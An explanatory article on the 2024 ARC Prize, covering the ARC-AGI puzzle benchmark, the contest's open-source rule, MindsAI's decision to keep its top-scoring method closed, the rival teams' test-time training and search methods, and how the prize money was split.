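# The 2024 ARC Prize and the top team that kept its method closed

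## The contest and its open-source condition

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest that pays for progress on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzle sets. The puzzles are easy for most people but were very hard for AI systems when the contest began. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the prize with a budget of just over $1 million, most of it Knoop's own money. A team could collect prize money only if it published its solution. MindsAI had the best result of 2024, scoring 55.5% on the hidden puzzles, but chose not to publish, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who published their solution and scored 53.5%.

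*On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Knoop liked to explain Chollet's definition with games. Engineers have built programs that beat people at chess, Go and poker, but they had to start almost from scratch for each new game, while a person can pick up an unfamiliar card game in an hour or so. A test of that ability needs tasks the solver has never practised, so Chollet gave every puzzle its own rule and only a few examples to learn it from.

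### How a puzzle works

A puzzle in the 2019 set, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few demonstration pairs (an input grid and the output grid that belongs to it) and a test grid whose output is missing. Each cell holds a digit from 0 to 9, which the contest's website displays as a colour. The solver has to find the rule that turns every demonstration input into its output, then apply that rule to the test grid. Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones:

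```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
input    output      input    output      input    output
2 0 0    0 0 2       0 0 0    0 0 0       3 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0       5 0 0    0 0 5       0 4 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0       0 5 0    0 5 0       0 0 6    ? ? ?
```

Several rules fit Demonstration 1 on its own. Mirroring the grid from left to right would move the 2 to the top right corner, but so would a quarter turn clockwise. Demonstration 2 rules out the quarter turn, which would put a 5 in the middle of the top row. Mirroring fits both pairs and gives a test output with the 3 at top right, the 4 in the centre and the 6 at bottom left. However, the rule "move anything in the left column to the right column and leave the rest alone" also fits both demonstrations, and it would leave the 6 where it is.

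Guillermo Barbadillo, who finished second, recorded Kaggle's scoring rule in his project notes, *Business Understanding*. A program had to give two predictions for every test grid. It earned one point if either matched the true output in every cell, and zero otherwise. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, and the final score was the share of all test outputs that the program got right.

A solver needs no language and no knowledge of the world beyond what small children have, such as that objects hold together and that shapes can be symmetrical or rotated. The colours are arbitrary, so swapping them would not change the puzzle.

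### Four sets of puzzles, one of which decides the prizes

By the summer of 2024 ARC-AGI-1 came in four parts.

| Set | Intended difficulty | Who could see it | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | Easy | Anyone | Practice |
| Public evaluation set | Hard | Anyone | A separate leaderboard without prizes |
| Semi-private evaluation set | Hard | Unpublished, but commercial models received it over the internet | Checking scores on the separate leaderboard |
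| Private evaluation set | Hard | A handful of people | Contest scores and prizes |

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains why the organisers keep the prize puzzles hidden. If programmers know the puzzles in advance, they can build their own insight into the program, and the score then measures the programmers rather than the program. Large language models raise a related problem because their training data includes GitHub, a code-hosting site that holds the public evaluation puzzles, their solutions, and years of programs that people wrote to solve them.

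Figures in the same announcement partly support this. The program that won the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved 39% of the public evaluation set but only 17% of the new semi-private one. The score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21% to 14%. A program by Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs and scored about the same on both sets (42% and 43%). The organisers had meant the evaluation sets to be equally hard and concluded that they were not. Possible causes included contamination, small samples, overfitting and uneven puzzle design, but the organisers could not tell which mattered most.

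The private set also had flaws. It held only 100 puzzles, which had not changed since 2019. When it announced the winners in December, ARC Prize (2024) estimated that entrants had made around 10,000 attempts at them over the years, enough to create some risk that programs had adapted to those particular puzzles. Teams in 2020 had already solved 49% of the puzzles between them, and all of those teams had used some form of brute-force search.

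### The contests before 2024

The 2020 contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data and machine-learning competitions, and the best entry solved about 20% of the private set. The successful method of those years was to study the public puzzles, write a small library of grid transformations by hand, and have a computer try combinations of them until one reproduced the demonstrations. This method involved no learning, and improvements to it raised the record to about 30%.

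Lab42, a non-profit AI laboratory in Davos, then ran two smaller contests with Chollet, the "ARCathons" of 2022 and 2023. About 300 teams entered in 2023. Knoop described nearly all of them as individuals or outsiders to AI research, with backgrounds in fields such as mechanical engineering, physics or video-game programming. By early 2024 the record was 33% (the organisers sometimes gave it as 34%), about thirteen points higher than four years earlier.

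None of these contests required entrants to share their code. Some winners shared theirs anyway, which let the organisers rerun the 2020 and 2022 programs on the semi-private set. But Knoop said in *The ARC Prize*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from four weeks into the 2024 contest, that the lack of a requirement had left the organisers with "pretty limited" information about past entrants' methods.

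### The 2024 rules and the money

The 2024 contest ran on Kaggle from 11 June to 10 November, with more than 1,400 teams taking part. Teams uploaded programs, and Kaggle ran them against the 100 hidden puzzles on a machine with a single P100 graphics processor and no internet connection. Each program had 12 hours to finish, an average of just over seven minutes per puzzle.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Knoop for the podcast, worked out that the card's 16 gigabytes of memory would hold a language model of about 8 billion parameters and not much more. He estimated that a full run would cost about one dollar for someone who owned the hardware, while Knoop thought it would cost $20 to $30 at cloud prices. Teams could train their models for as long as they liked beforehand and continue training them during the 12 hours. They could also use downloadable models such as Meta's Llama 3, but the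 ban on internet access excluded GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which run only on their owners' servers.

These limits drew immediate complaints, which ARC Prize (2024) answered in an update the day after the launch. The limit on computing power followed from Chollet's definition, because a program with unlimited computing power could try every possible rule, which would not be efficient. Kaggle was also donating the machines. The allowance was already more than double that of 2023, when entrants had a weaker processor for five hours. Cutting off the internet made cheating harder and kept the hidden puzzles from leaking. A few weeks later, the organisers also lowered each team's daily limit from five entries to three, as ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (2024) reported, because a team that sees its score after every attempt can slowly tune a program to puzzles it has never seen.

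The largest prize was the Grand Prize, for a score of at least 85% on the private evaluation set. It was worth $500,000 at the launch and $600,000 by the autumn. The organisers at first described 85% as average human performance on the public evaluation set, but withdrew the claim within a day because the published human studies had used the easier training puzzles. They had considered targets as high as 95% or 100%, and admitted that 85% was "somewhat arbitrary".

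Nobody expected a Grand Prize winner in the first year. Knoop had assumed before the launch that it would take at least three or four. So there were also "progress prizes", which the organisers would pay whether or not anyone reached 85%. By the autumn these came to $125,000:

- $50,000 for top scores: $25,000 for first place, $10,000 for second, and $5,000 each for third, fourth and fifth.
- $75,000 for papers, which the organisers judged on their ideas.

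A team that led the field without coming near 85% was therefore competing for $25,000, plus whatever a paper might bring.

### What a team had to publish

In the first-day update, the organisers required anyone claiming prize money, whether a progress prize or the Grand Prize, to put "fully reproducible methods and code" into the public domain. The contest description on Kaggle, which one entrant copied into a GitHub repository named *ARC Prize 2024*, had only the looser wording that "winning solutions will be open-sourced".

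ARC Prize (2025) described the open-source condition in most detail on its competition page for the following year. Entrants had to release all code and methods they wrote themselves under "a permissive public domain license", such as CC0 or MIT-0, which both let anyone reuse the work for any purpose without credit. Third-party code needed only an open-source licence that allows public sharing, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3, because entrants cannot give away rights in other people's work. The page's list of changes since 2024 includes a new rule about when teams must publish but doesn't mention licences, so the licence terms were probably much the same in 2024. ARC Prize kept them word for word in 2026.

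Knoop argued for the condition on the grounds that the leading AI companies had stopped telling anyone how their systems worked. In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, an interview from two weeks after the launch, he said that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 contained no technical detail and that Google's on Gemini did not explain how the model handled very long inputs. Earlier, he said, each group could take the next step only because the one before had published. Researchers at Google published a method for turning one sequence of words into another, a researcher at Jacobs University in Germany added the mechanism known as attention, a Google team built the transformer out of attention and published that in 2017, and OpenAI then used the transformer for its GPT models. Once language models became commercially valuable, companies had a reason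 to stop publishing.

The prize was a small attempt to encourage openness. Knoop expected ARC-AGI to remain unsolved for several years, and he wanted each contest to end with new public code so that all teams would begin the next round from the best methods of the last. He also thought that prizes work only in a narrow range of cases, where progress is short of ideas, a small team could supply the missing one, and others can quickly inspect the result and build on it, which they cannot do if even a high-scoring solution stays secret.

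### Scores first, publication later

Teams could enter the contest without committing to publish their solutions. Knoop told Labenz that the organisers would check eligibility at the end, going down the ranking to find the first five teams that qualified, and that qualifying required a commitment to publish. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), teams could submit programs until 10 November and papers until 12 November. They then had until 24 November to release their code, and the organisers would name the winners on 6 December. An unpublished solution would be ineligible for prizes and would lose its place on the final leaderboard.

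Throughout the five-month contest, Kaggle's live leaderboard displayed results on the private evaluation set, the same 100 puzzles that decided the prizes. Investors and employers could therefore see a team at the top of the table before it decided whether to open-source its code to claim the prize. The organisers changed this order in 2025.

The organisers knew that a top team might keep its method private. Labenz suggested that a high scorer might prefer to raise money for a start-up or sell itself to a large technology company, and Knoop agreed that there was "a chance that actually happens". Company founders were already joking on Twitter about $10 million salaries for anyone who brought them a solution and kept the code private. Knoop said the contest would continue until somebody solved ARC-AGI in the open, and that a secret success would help bring this about. He recalled that in the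 2020 contest, one team moved a few points ahead after a month or two of little progress, and everyone else caught up within days, apparently because they now knew it was possible.

That answer addresses the case where a team keeps a solution to the whole benchmark secret. It is less useful when the leader is still far from 85% and the community loses a year's access to the best method available. By the autumn this was a real possibility. The contest's homepage (ARC Prize, 2024) listed MindsAI in first place with 48%, eight percentage points ahead of Barbadillo, and the ARChitects were not yet among the top five.

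## How the closed leader and its open rivals solved the puzzles

MindsAI (Jack Cole, Mohamed Osman and Michael Hodel) already held the record on the private evaluation set, 33%, before the 2024 contest began. An early version of its program had won the 2023 ARCathon, according to Cole and Osman's *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025).

MindsAI had 39% eleven days after the launch, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024). By mid-July it had 41%, the first score above 40% on the private set. Only six teams had beaten the open-source template programs by then, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3*. Cole announced 43% on 22 July in a post reprinted in ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 4* (2024). At the end of August, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 6* (2024) announced a "13% increase" in the record. MindsAI already had 43%, so the organisers must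 have meant a rise of 13 percentage points from the original 33%, to 46%. Only four teams had more than 30% at that time. MindsAI reached 48% in the autumn and 55.5% by the close on 10 November.

### Test-time training on one puzzle

MindsAI used transduction. Its language model read the puzzle as a string of digits and wrote out the answer grid without first stating a rule. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so it can learn a new puzzle's rule only from the examples in its prompt. MindsAI also retrained the model during the 12-hour run, using the solved demonstration pairs that come with each hidden puzzle.

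The mirroring puzzle from the previous section has two demonstrations and a test grid with a 3, a 4 and a 6 on the diagonal. Test-time training would handle it like this:

1. **Hold out one pair.** The program sets aside the output of Demonstration 2 and treats its input as a test grid. This makes a smaller puzzle with a known answer.
2. **Augment.** The program makes many copies of the smaller puzzle, each rotated, reflected, recoloured or reordered at random. Every grid in a copy gets the same rotation and the same new colours, so the copy still follows a single rule. After a quarter turn, for example, "mirror left to right" becomes "mirror top to bottom".
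3. **Fine-tune.** The model predicts the held-out output in each copy, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights towards the correct answer. Demonstration 1 on its own also fits a quarter turn, but a model that tries a quarter turn gets the held-out grid wrong, so the adjustment pushes it towards mirroring.
4. **Predict.** The retrained model now gets the real test grid along with both demonstrations. It answers several times, each time for a different rotation or reflection of the puzzle.
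5. **Undo and vote.** The program turns every predicted grid back to the original orientation and counts how often each one occurs.

With eight versions of the puzzle, five predictions might put the 6 at bottom left, two might leave it at bottom right, and one might have a stray cell. The program would submit the grids with five and two votes as its two guesses. Cole and Osman argue that voting works because a puzzle has one right answer and many wrong ones, so wrong predictions tend to differ from one another. Voting can't help when the model makes the same mistake in every orientation.

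### What MindsAI disclosed, and when

Rivals could learn the outline of this method while the contest was running. Cole and Osman had written about their training methods on Lab42's website in 2023, Cole had given Lab42 an interview, and the team explained its approach on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Outsiders therefore knew that MindsAI used a language model from Google's T5 family, trained it on synthetic and augmented puzzles, fine-tuned it again on the hidden puzzles, and chose its answers by voting. They did not have the code, the full training data or the settings.

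Cole and Osman published their paper in June 2025, seven months after the contest closed. A footnote credits Hodel, who is not an author, with a significant part in the 2024 result. The model was LongT5, a version of T5 that accepts long inputs. Its separate encoder lets every cell of the puzzle influence the reading of every other cell. Most current language models read from left to right, so they process an input grid before reaching its output. Cole and Osman found that LongT5 did substantially better than left-to-right models of similar size, but they couldn't tell whether the reading order or another design difference was responsible.

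The paper also describes the training data, which included computer-generated puzzles about symmetry, counting and repairing damaged patterns, as well as ordinary text and programming exercises. The programming exercises helped more than the ordinary language tasks. For some of the computer-generated puzzles, the model had to predict the output grid and name the operations that produced it. Training on both tasks worked better than training on either alone.

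Cole and Osman measured what each part of the method contributed on the private evaluation set:

| Model | Puzzle training data | Single prediction, weights fixed | Voting, weights fixed | Test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LongT5 | About 10% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base LongT5 | All | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large LongT5 | About 10% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

For the base model, voting multiplied the score by 2.6, and test-time training then tripled it. Even with a tenth of the data, the large model beat the base model while their weights stayed fixed, but it fell well behind once both were retrained. Cole and Osman conclude that long training on similar puzzles prepares a model to learn a new one quickly. They suggest that basic concepts, such as every input having an output, become encoded in the early layers of the network and leave room for new ideas.

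The experiment doesn't establish this. Cole and Osman lacked the resources to train the small and large models on all the data, so they used a tenth of it. They report no base model trained on a tenth, so their comparison with the base model changes both size and training data. Large models also take longer to retrain, which matters under a time limit. Cole and Osman reply that retraining time can't be the whole explanation, because the small model gained less from retraining than the base model did. They give the limit for these tests as two hours, although the contest allowed 12, so either the runs were shorter or the figure is a misprint.

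They also give the team's best private-set score of 2024 as 58%, but the official result was 55.5%, and they do not explain the difference. The higher score may come from a run that finished after the deadline, as the ARChitects' best run did.

### The ARChitects' open method

The ARChitects were Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff of Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz and David Hartmann of Lambda, a cloud computing company that lent them a server with eight H100 processors. Their paper, *The LLM ARChitect*, described the whole method and linked to the code.

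They started from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base, a downloadable model with 8 billion parameters that reads text from left to right. Its vocabulary had more than 120,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), some of which stood for two or three digits. The team cut the vocabulary to 64 tokens so that each grid cell was exactly one token. To fit the model into 16 gigabytes of memory, they stored its weights in 4-bit form and trained small added matrices instead of the weights, a technique called LoRA.

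The team then trained the model in two stages. The first, before uploading it, used about 368,000 augmented examples. Some 294,000 of these came from RE-ARC, a set of programs that generate new examples for the 400 public training puzzles. Hodel, of MindsAI, had written and published RE-ARC, so four-fifths of the open winner's initial training examples came from code by a member of the closed team. The rest came from the public evaluation set and ConceptARC, a separate collection of similar puzzles.

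The second stage was test-time training on a Kaggle machine with two T4 processors. The team split the hidden puzzles in half and trained one copy of the model on each half, which took about five hours and 20 minutes. Further training on each individual puzzle raised the score slightly, but not enough to justify the extra time.

#### Searching for candidate answers

A language model writes a grid one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Always taking the most likely token can lead to a poor grid, because one early mistake can spoil the rest. Random sampling can return the same grid repeatedly and still miss a better one. The ARChitects instead used a depth-first search, which follows every branch until its total probability falls below a cutoff.

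Suppose the cutoff is 10% and the model has written half a grid with a combined probability of 60%. It gives the next cell a 70% chance of being blue, 28% of being red and 2% of being green. The three continuations then have probabilities of 42%, 16.8% and 1.2%. The search drops green because it is below the cutoff, follows blue to the end of the grid, and then goes back to follow red. It always finds every complete answer with a probability above 10%, and there can be at most nine of these. The team repeated the search on 8 to 16 augmented versions of each puzzle and pooled the results.

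Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, tested a refined form of the method on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The search took nine and a half hours with a 9% cutoff, while drawing four random answers for each version of a puzzle took almost 40 hours. Random sampling produced the right grid for slightly more puzzles (77.3% against 76.0%), but it also produced nearly twice as many candidates, which made the right one harder to pick out. It finally scored 70.8%, against 71.6% for the search.

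#### Choosing the answer that holds up from every angle

To choose between candidates, the ARChitects used the same model as a judge. They rotated, reflected and recoloured the puzzle together with each candidate answer, and had the model calculate how probable the answer was in each version. They then multiplied the probabilities:

```
score(answer) = P1(answer) × P2(answer) × ... × Pm(answer)
```

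Here P1 is the probability in the first version of the puzzle, P2 in the second, and so on. An invented example with three candidates and four versions shows why they multiplied the probabilities instead of averaging them. Candidate A is correct.

| Candidate | Original | Reflected | Quarter turn | Half turn | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0016 |
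| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.00014 |

Averaging the probabilities would submit B and C and miss the right answer, A. Multiplying them puts A first, because B and C each have a probability near zero in one view of the puzzle. In the 2025 tests, multiplying scored 71.6% and averaging scored 66.6%.

The different versions help because the model reads grids row by row. It can have trouble with a vertical line, whose cells are far apart in the text, but transposing the grid puts those cells in a single row. MindsAI had dealt with a similar weakness by choosing a model with an encoder.

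Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, based on a known result about combining probability estimates. Let P be the true distribution over answers. Combine the m versions by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, and divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1. The distance between the truth and this combined estimate, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), is then

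```
KL(P, combined) = average of KL(P, Pj) over all versions j + log Z
```

Z is at most 1, so log Z is zero or negative, and it is zero only when all versions agree. The combined estimate is therefore at least as good as the versions are on average, and better whenever they disagree. The theorem does not guarantee that the combined estimate beats the best single version.

#### No sign of induction

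The organisers' technical report on the contest says the ARChitects combined transduction with induction, but the team's own paper contradicts this. The model predicts grids token by token, and the system never writes a program for a puzzle's rule and runs it. The error may come from ARC-Heavy, a set of synthetic puzzles from a research group that did combine the two approaches. However, the ARChitects used only the set's grids for training, and the 53.5% model was not trained on it at all. A model that was trained on it scored 56.5%, one point above MindsAI's official result, but the run finished after the deadline and didn't count.

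### Two other routes to 40%

Guillermo Barbadillo built his entry, Omni-ARC, around a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters. He thought a model would understand the grids better if it learned several tasks about them. The final version learned to predict outputs and to generate new input grids that would suit a given puzzle. In an early test, adding the second task raised his score on the public evaluation set from 10.7% to 13.1%. According to his *Solution Summary*, he then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of the 100 hidden puzzles, for about 300 steps each, and took a vote over 96 predictions. The winning program from 2020 ran at the same time on the CPU, and Omni-ARC submitted one guess from the model and one from that program. Barbadillo also spent about three weeks writing Python solutions to 285 training puzzles to teach the model induction.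 The resulting model solved 5% of the public evaluation puzzles and only one puzzle on the private set, in what he called a lucky submission.

The competitor known as alijs also scored 40%, using brute-force search, the kind of method that dominated the 2020 contest. Such a search looks for a program that fits the demonstrations, so it is induction without a language model. ARC Prize links to the entry's code but lists no paper. On this set of 100 puzzles, search could still match a small retrained network, even one that also used the 2020 search program. This is less surprising because the 2020 teams had already solved many of these puzzles by search.

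### How much retraining added

All three teams that used test-time training measured a large gain from it. One of Barbadillo's models went from 11 solved puzzles to 33 on the private set, and MindsAI's base model went from 13% to 39%. On the public evaluation set, Franzen and colleagues started at 18.3% and reached 44.5% with test-time training alone. Their score rose to 62.5% when they added predictions from 16 augmented versions, to 67.6% when they also multiplied probabilities, and to 71.6% with the depth-first search. Test-time training gave the largest single gain, but the other three steps together added slightly more.

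The organisers went further in their technical report, stating that no transduction system with frozen weights had scored above 11%. That fits Barbadillo's result but not the figures Cole and Osman published later, in which voting alone brought the base model to 13% and the large one to 18%. OpenAI's o3 soon made the claim look dated too. Franzen and colleagues list it at 82.8% on the public evaluation set, at about $17 per puzzle. Its weights stay fixed while it answers, but it writes out long chains of reasoning first, so it isn't directly comparable to the small models on Kaggle.

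### Rebuilding the idea without the code

According to the organisers' technical report, MindsAI's work "inspired many teams to invent their own" versions of test-time training. The clearest evidence comes from Barbadillo, who called his solution an extension of the MindsAI approach and wrote that the interviews contained "little information but enough to make educated guesses". The ARChitects cited nothing by MindsAI in their 2024 paper, but in 2025 they credited Cole with first suggesting the technique for ARC. Cole and Osman, who have an interest in the claim, say that two academic groups also built on their work. One of the groups, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, wrote a paper that made the method widely known.

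MindsAI had already described the main steps and Barbadillo worked out the details, so "invent" is too strong a word for what he did. It fits the ARChitects better because, although they borrowed the general idea of test-time training, they developed their own search and their own way of choosing answers. MindsAI's 2025 paper describes neither.

The lack of MindsAI's code probably slowed its rivals. MindsAI passed 40% in July, and Barbadillo did so only in the autumn. He first attempted the multi-task version on 29 September, according to his work log, *Iteration 34. Developing Omni-ARC* (2024). But his model was far smaller than the ARChitects', and larger ones were too slow for his method, so having the code might not have closed the gap. The ARChitects finished two points behind MindsAI without the code.

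## December 2024: who was paid and who was not

MindsAI did not release its code by the 24 November deadline, and on 6 December the organisers named five other teams as winners. In its announcement, ARC Prize (2024) mentioned MindsAI's score of 55.5% only in a note under the results. No team won the Grand Prize, which required 85%, because the best score was almost 30 points too low.

The last column of this table shows what each team would have received if MindsAI had published and nothing else had changed.

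| Team | Score on the private evaluation set | Prize | Prize if MindsAI had published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | None (ineligible) | $25,000 |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| alijs | 40% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| William Wu | 37% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 | None |

MindsAI's decision to keep its method closed did not change the $50,000 total that the organisers paid out, but it moved $25,000 of it to three rivals. The ARChitects received $15,000 more than they would have otherwise, Barbadillo received $5,000 more, and PoohAI received $5,000 instead of nothing. Wu and alijs each finished one place higher but won the same amount.

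The official results name only MindsAI as having withheld its solution. The ranking includes only teams that published, so another high scorer could also have withheld its solution and gone unmentioned.

### Two points on 100 puzzles

The two-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects decided the ranking, but it says little about whose method was better. Suppose the 100 hidden puzzles are a random sample from a much larger pool. A team's score would then vary with the sample, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard error, where p is the team's score:

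```
standard error  = √(p × (1 − p) / 100)
MindsAI:          √(0.555 × 0.445 / 100) = 0.050, or 5 points
The ARChitects:   √(0.535 × 0.465 / 100) = 0.050, or 5 points
```

If each team had attempted a different set of 100 puzzles, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 7 points, more than three times the actual gap.

Both teams faced the same puzzles, so an unusually hard sample would have lowered both scores. The uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how many puzzles only one of the teams solved. If MindsAI solved eleven that the ARChitects missed, and the ARChitects solved nine that MindsAI missed, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. It is smallest, at 1.4 points, if MindsAI solved everything the ARChitects did and two more. Even then, the only evidence that MindsAI's method was better would be those two puzzles,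 and if the methods were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that MindsAI was the team that solved both.

The 1,430 teams made 17,789 entries, about 12 each, and could see every score, which also added some luck to the results. The ARChitects' late run, which scored 56.5%, also suggests that the top two teams were roughly level. The 13.5-point gap between the ARChitects and Barbadillo is much harder to explain by chance.

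### The paper awards

The organisers spent more on prizes for papers than on prizes for high scores. They had promised $75,000 for the three best papers and added $12,500 for runners-up. None of the three winning papers describes a system from the top five.

#### First prize: induction and transduction solve different puzzles

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) won the $50,000 first prize for *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, a controlled comparison of the two approaches. They trained two copies of the same language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program for each puzzle's rule, and the other learned to predict the answer grid directly.

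This required a large supply of puzzles with known rules. The team first wrote 100 Python programs by hand, called "seeds", for puzzles in the public training set. Each seed had an English description, a function that applied the rule, and another that generated suitable input grids. A language model recombined the descriptions into new ones and wrote code for them, and running that code produced new puzzles. Writing more seeds soon stopped helping, but generating more puzzles from the same seeds kept raising the score.

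The two models solved similar numbers of the public evaluation puzzles, but each failed most of the puzzles the other solved. To rule out chance, Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind from different random starting points. Copies of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles. Induction did better on counting and on rules that combine several steps, while transduction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

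The two approaches are easy to combine because a computer can check a program against the demonstrations. The full system wrote up to 20,000 programs per puzzle and used the transduction model only if none of them reproduced every demonstration. About 9% of the programs that passed this check still got the test grid wrong, as the left-column rule would in the mirroring puzzle. On the public evaluation set, induction alone scored 38% and transduction with test-time training scored 43%. Together they reached 56.75%, close to the human average of 60.2%.

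The full system needed far more compute than Kaggle allowed. Li and colleagues entered a reduced version, with no test-time training and only a few hundred programs per puzzle, and it scored 19% on the private set, about half of PoohAI's score. Induction alone scored 4%. The reduced version scored 36.5% on the public evaluation set, which is a reason to discount the other public results too.

Training on 400,000 artificial puzzles may also seem to defeat the purpose of a test of learning from few examples. Li and colleagues reply that their real training data were the seeds, 160 of them by the end, and that computation produced the rest. They concede that the method uses a lot of computing power and that the system starts from knowledge people wrote into the seeds rather than knowledge it discovered itself.

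#### Second prize: what makes test-time training work

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) won $20,000 for analyzing the technique that MindsAI had used. (At the time of the award, the paper's title ended in "Abstract Reasoning".) The MIT group released its code, so other teams could get a working version of test-time training without waiting for MindsAI.

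They started with a small model of 1 billion parameters and 80 of the public evaluation puzzles. Test-time training raised the number it solved about sixfold. They then changed one part of the method at a time:

- Without augmentation, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles.
- When it trained on single input-output pairs, instead of on small puzzles made by holding out one pair, it solved 38% fewer.
- When all the puzzles shared one set of added weights, instead of having one set each, it solved 24% fewer.

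The last result differs from that of the ARChitects, who gained only a little from training on each puzzle separately. The two teams used different models and training data, and the ARChitects had to stay within Kaggle's time limit.

Akyürek and colleagues' training method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation puzzles. They then applied it to the transduction model that Li's group had released and reached 53.0%. Adding Li's program-writing model raised the score to about 62% (the paper gives both 61.9% and 62.8%). They had chosen some of their settings using 80 of the 400 puzzles, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. The joint entry scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

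This joint work also tested how different induction and transduction are. Li's transduction model had solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that the program-writing model solved, but with the MIT group's test-time training it solved 73.5% of them. So part of the difference came from how well the transduction model had been trained. Adding programs still raised the score by about nine points, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that test-time training can't fully replace programs.

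Akyürek and colleagues also tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks. Given ten worked examples per task, the model scored 50.5% with fixed weights and 57.8% with test-time training. The gains were largest on tasks with a regular structure, such as matching brackets. The score fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which takes step-by-step calculation.

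#### Third prize: searching for a rule made of numbers

The $5,000 third prize went to Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, for a method that falls between the other two. Their system represents a puzzle's rule as a list of 256 numbers and searches for the right list, much as an induction system searches for the right program. It handles a new puzzle in four steps:

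1. One network, the encoder, turns each demonstration pair into a list of numbers, and the system averages the lists.
2. A second network, the decoder, uses the averaged list to predict the demonstration outputs from their inputs.
3. The system calculates which small changes to the list would make the correct outputs more probable, makes those changes, and repeats. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
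4. The decoder applies the best list it has found to the test grid.

Written as a formula, with z standing for the list, the search looks for

```
the z that maximises  Σ log P(output_i | input_i, z)
```

where the sum runs over the demonstrations. A z that explains all the demonstrations should also work on the test grid, although, as with a Python program, there is no guarantee.

Macfarlane and Bonnet first tried this on a toy problem in which a blue cell marks where to paste a hidden pattern. On patterns unlike those in its training data, the system reached 88% after 100 steps of search, while test-time training of a comparable network never got above 2%.

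The advantage mostly disappeared on ARC. The team trained a network of 178 million parameters, far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models, on Hodel's RE-ARC examples. According to the paper's 2025 revision, search doubled the network's score on the public evaluation set from 7.75% to 15.5%, but test-time training reached 16%. Search was clearly better (80% against 58.75%) only on the public training puzzles, which resemble the RE-ARC examples. Macfarlane and Bonnet blame the lack of variety in their training data. That is plausible, but they had not yet tested it by training the system on more varied puzzles.

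#### What the paper money bought

*ARC Prize 2024* lists five runners-up, who received $2,500 each:

- Franzen and colleagues, *The LLM ARChitect*
- Barbadillo, *Omni-ARC*
- Fletcher-Hill, *Mini-ARC*
- Ouellette, *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*
- Puget, *A 2D nGPT Model For ARC Prize*

The ARChitects therefore earned $27,500 in total and Barbadillo $12,500. Both were well behind Li and colleagues, whose contest entry had scored 19%.

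A leaderboard prize rewards whatever works best now on one cheap machine within 12 hours. It would have given nothing to Li's finding, which needed far more computing power to show its value, or to Macfarlane and Bonnet's search, which was still at an early stage. The paper awards supported both. Other researchers could use Li's models and data immediately, as the MIT group did and as the ARChitects did in their late run.

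The weakness of paper awards is that judges have to decide which ideas are promising without a hidden test to check their judgment against. The awards also can't make a team share a strong working system. MindsAI could have competed for both the $50,000 and the $25,000 and still kept its code.

### Why a leading team might not publish

Mohamed Osman of MindsAI discussed the decision in an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, which Metacast's *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) dates to 22 March 2025. According to a third-party summary on VoiceRank, he explained why $25,000 was not enough to justify sharing the team's full pipeline. The summary paraphrases Osman and leaves open how much would have been enough and what else the team considered. By the time of the interview, MindsAI had become part of Tufa Labs, a new AI research lab in Zurich. It is unclear whether the two were already in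 talks when the November deadline passed.

The prize structure gave any leading team a reason to hesitate, whatever MindsAI's own motives were. Publishing would bring $25,000 and some credit, but it would also give every rival the best available starting point for the next contest. The organisers had promised to run the contest again in 2025, and the $600,000 Grand Prize was still open. If a team expected the same Grand Prize the next year, it could compare the two sums:

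```
$25,000 / $600,000 = 0.042
```

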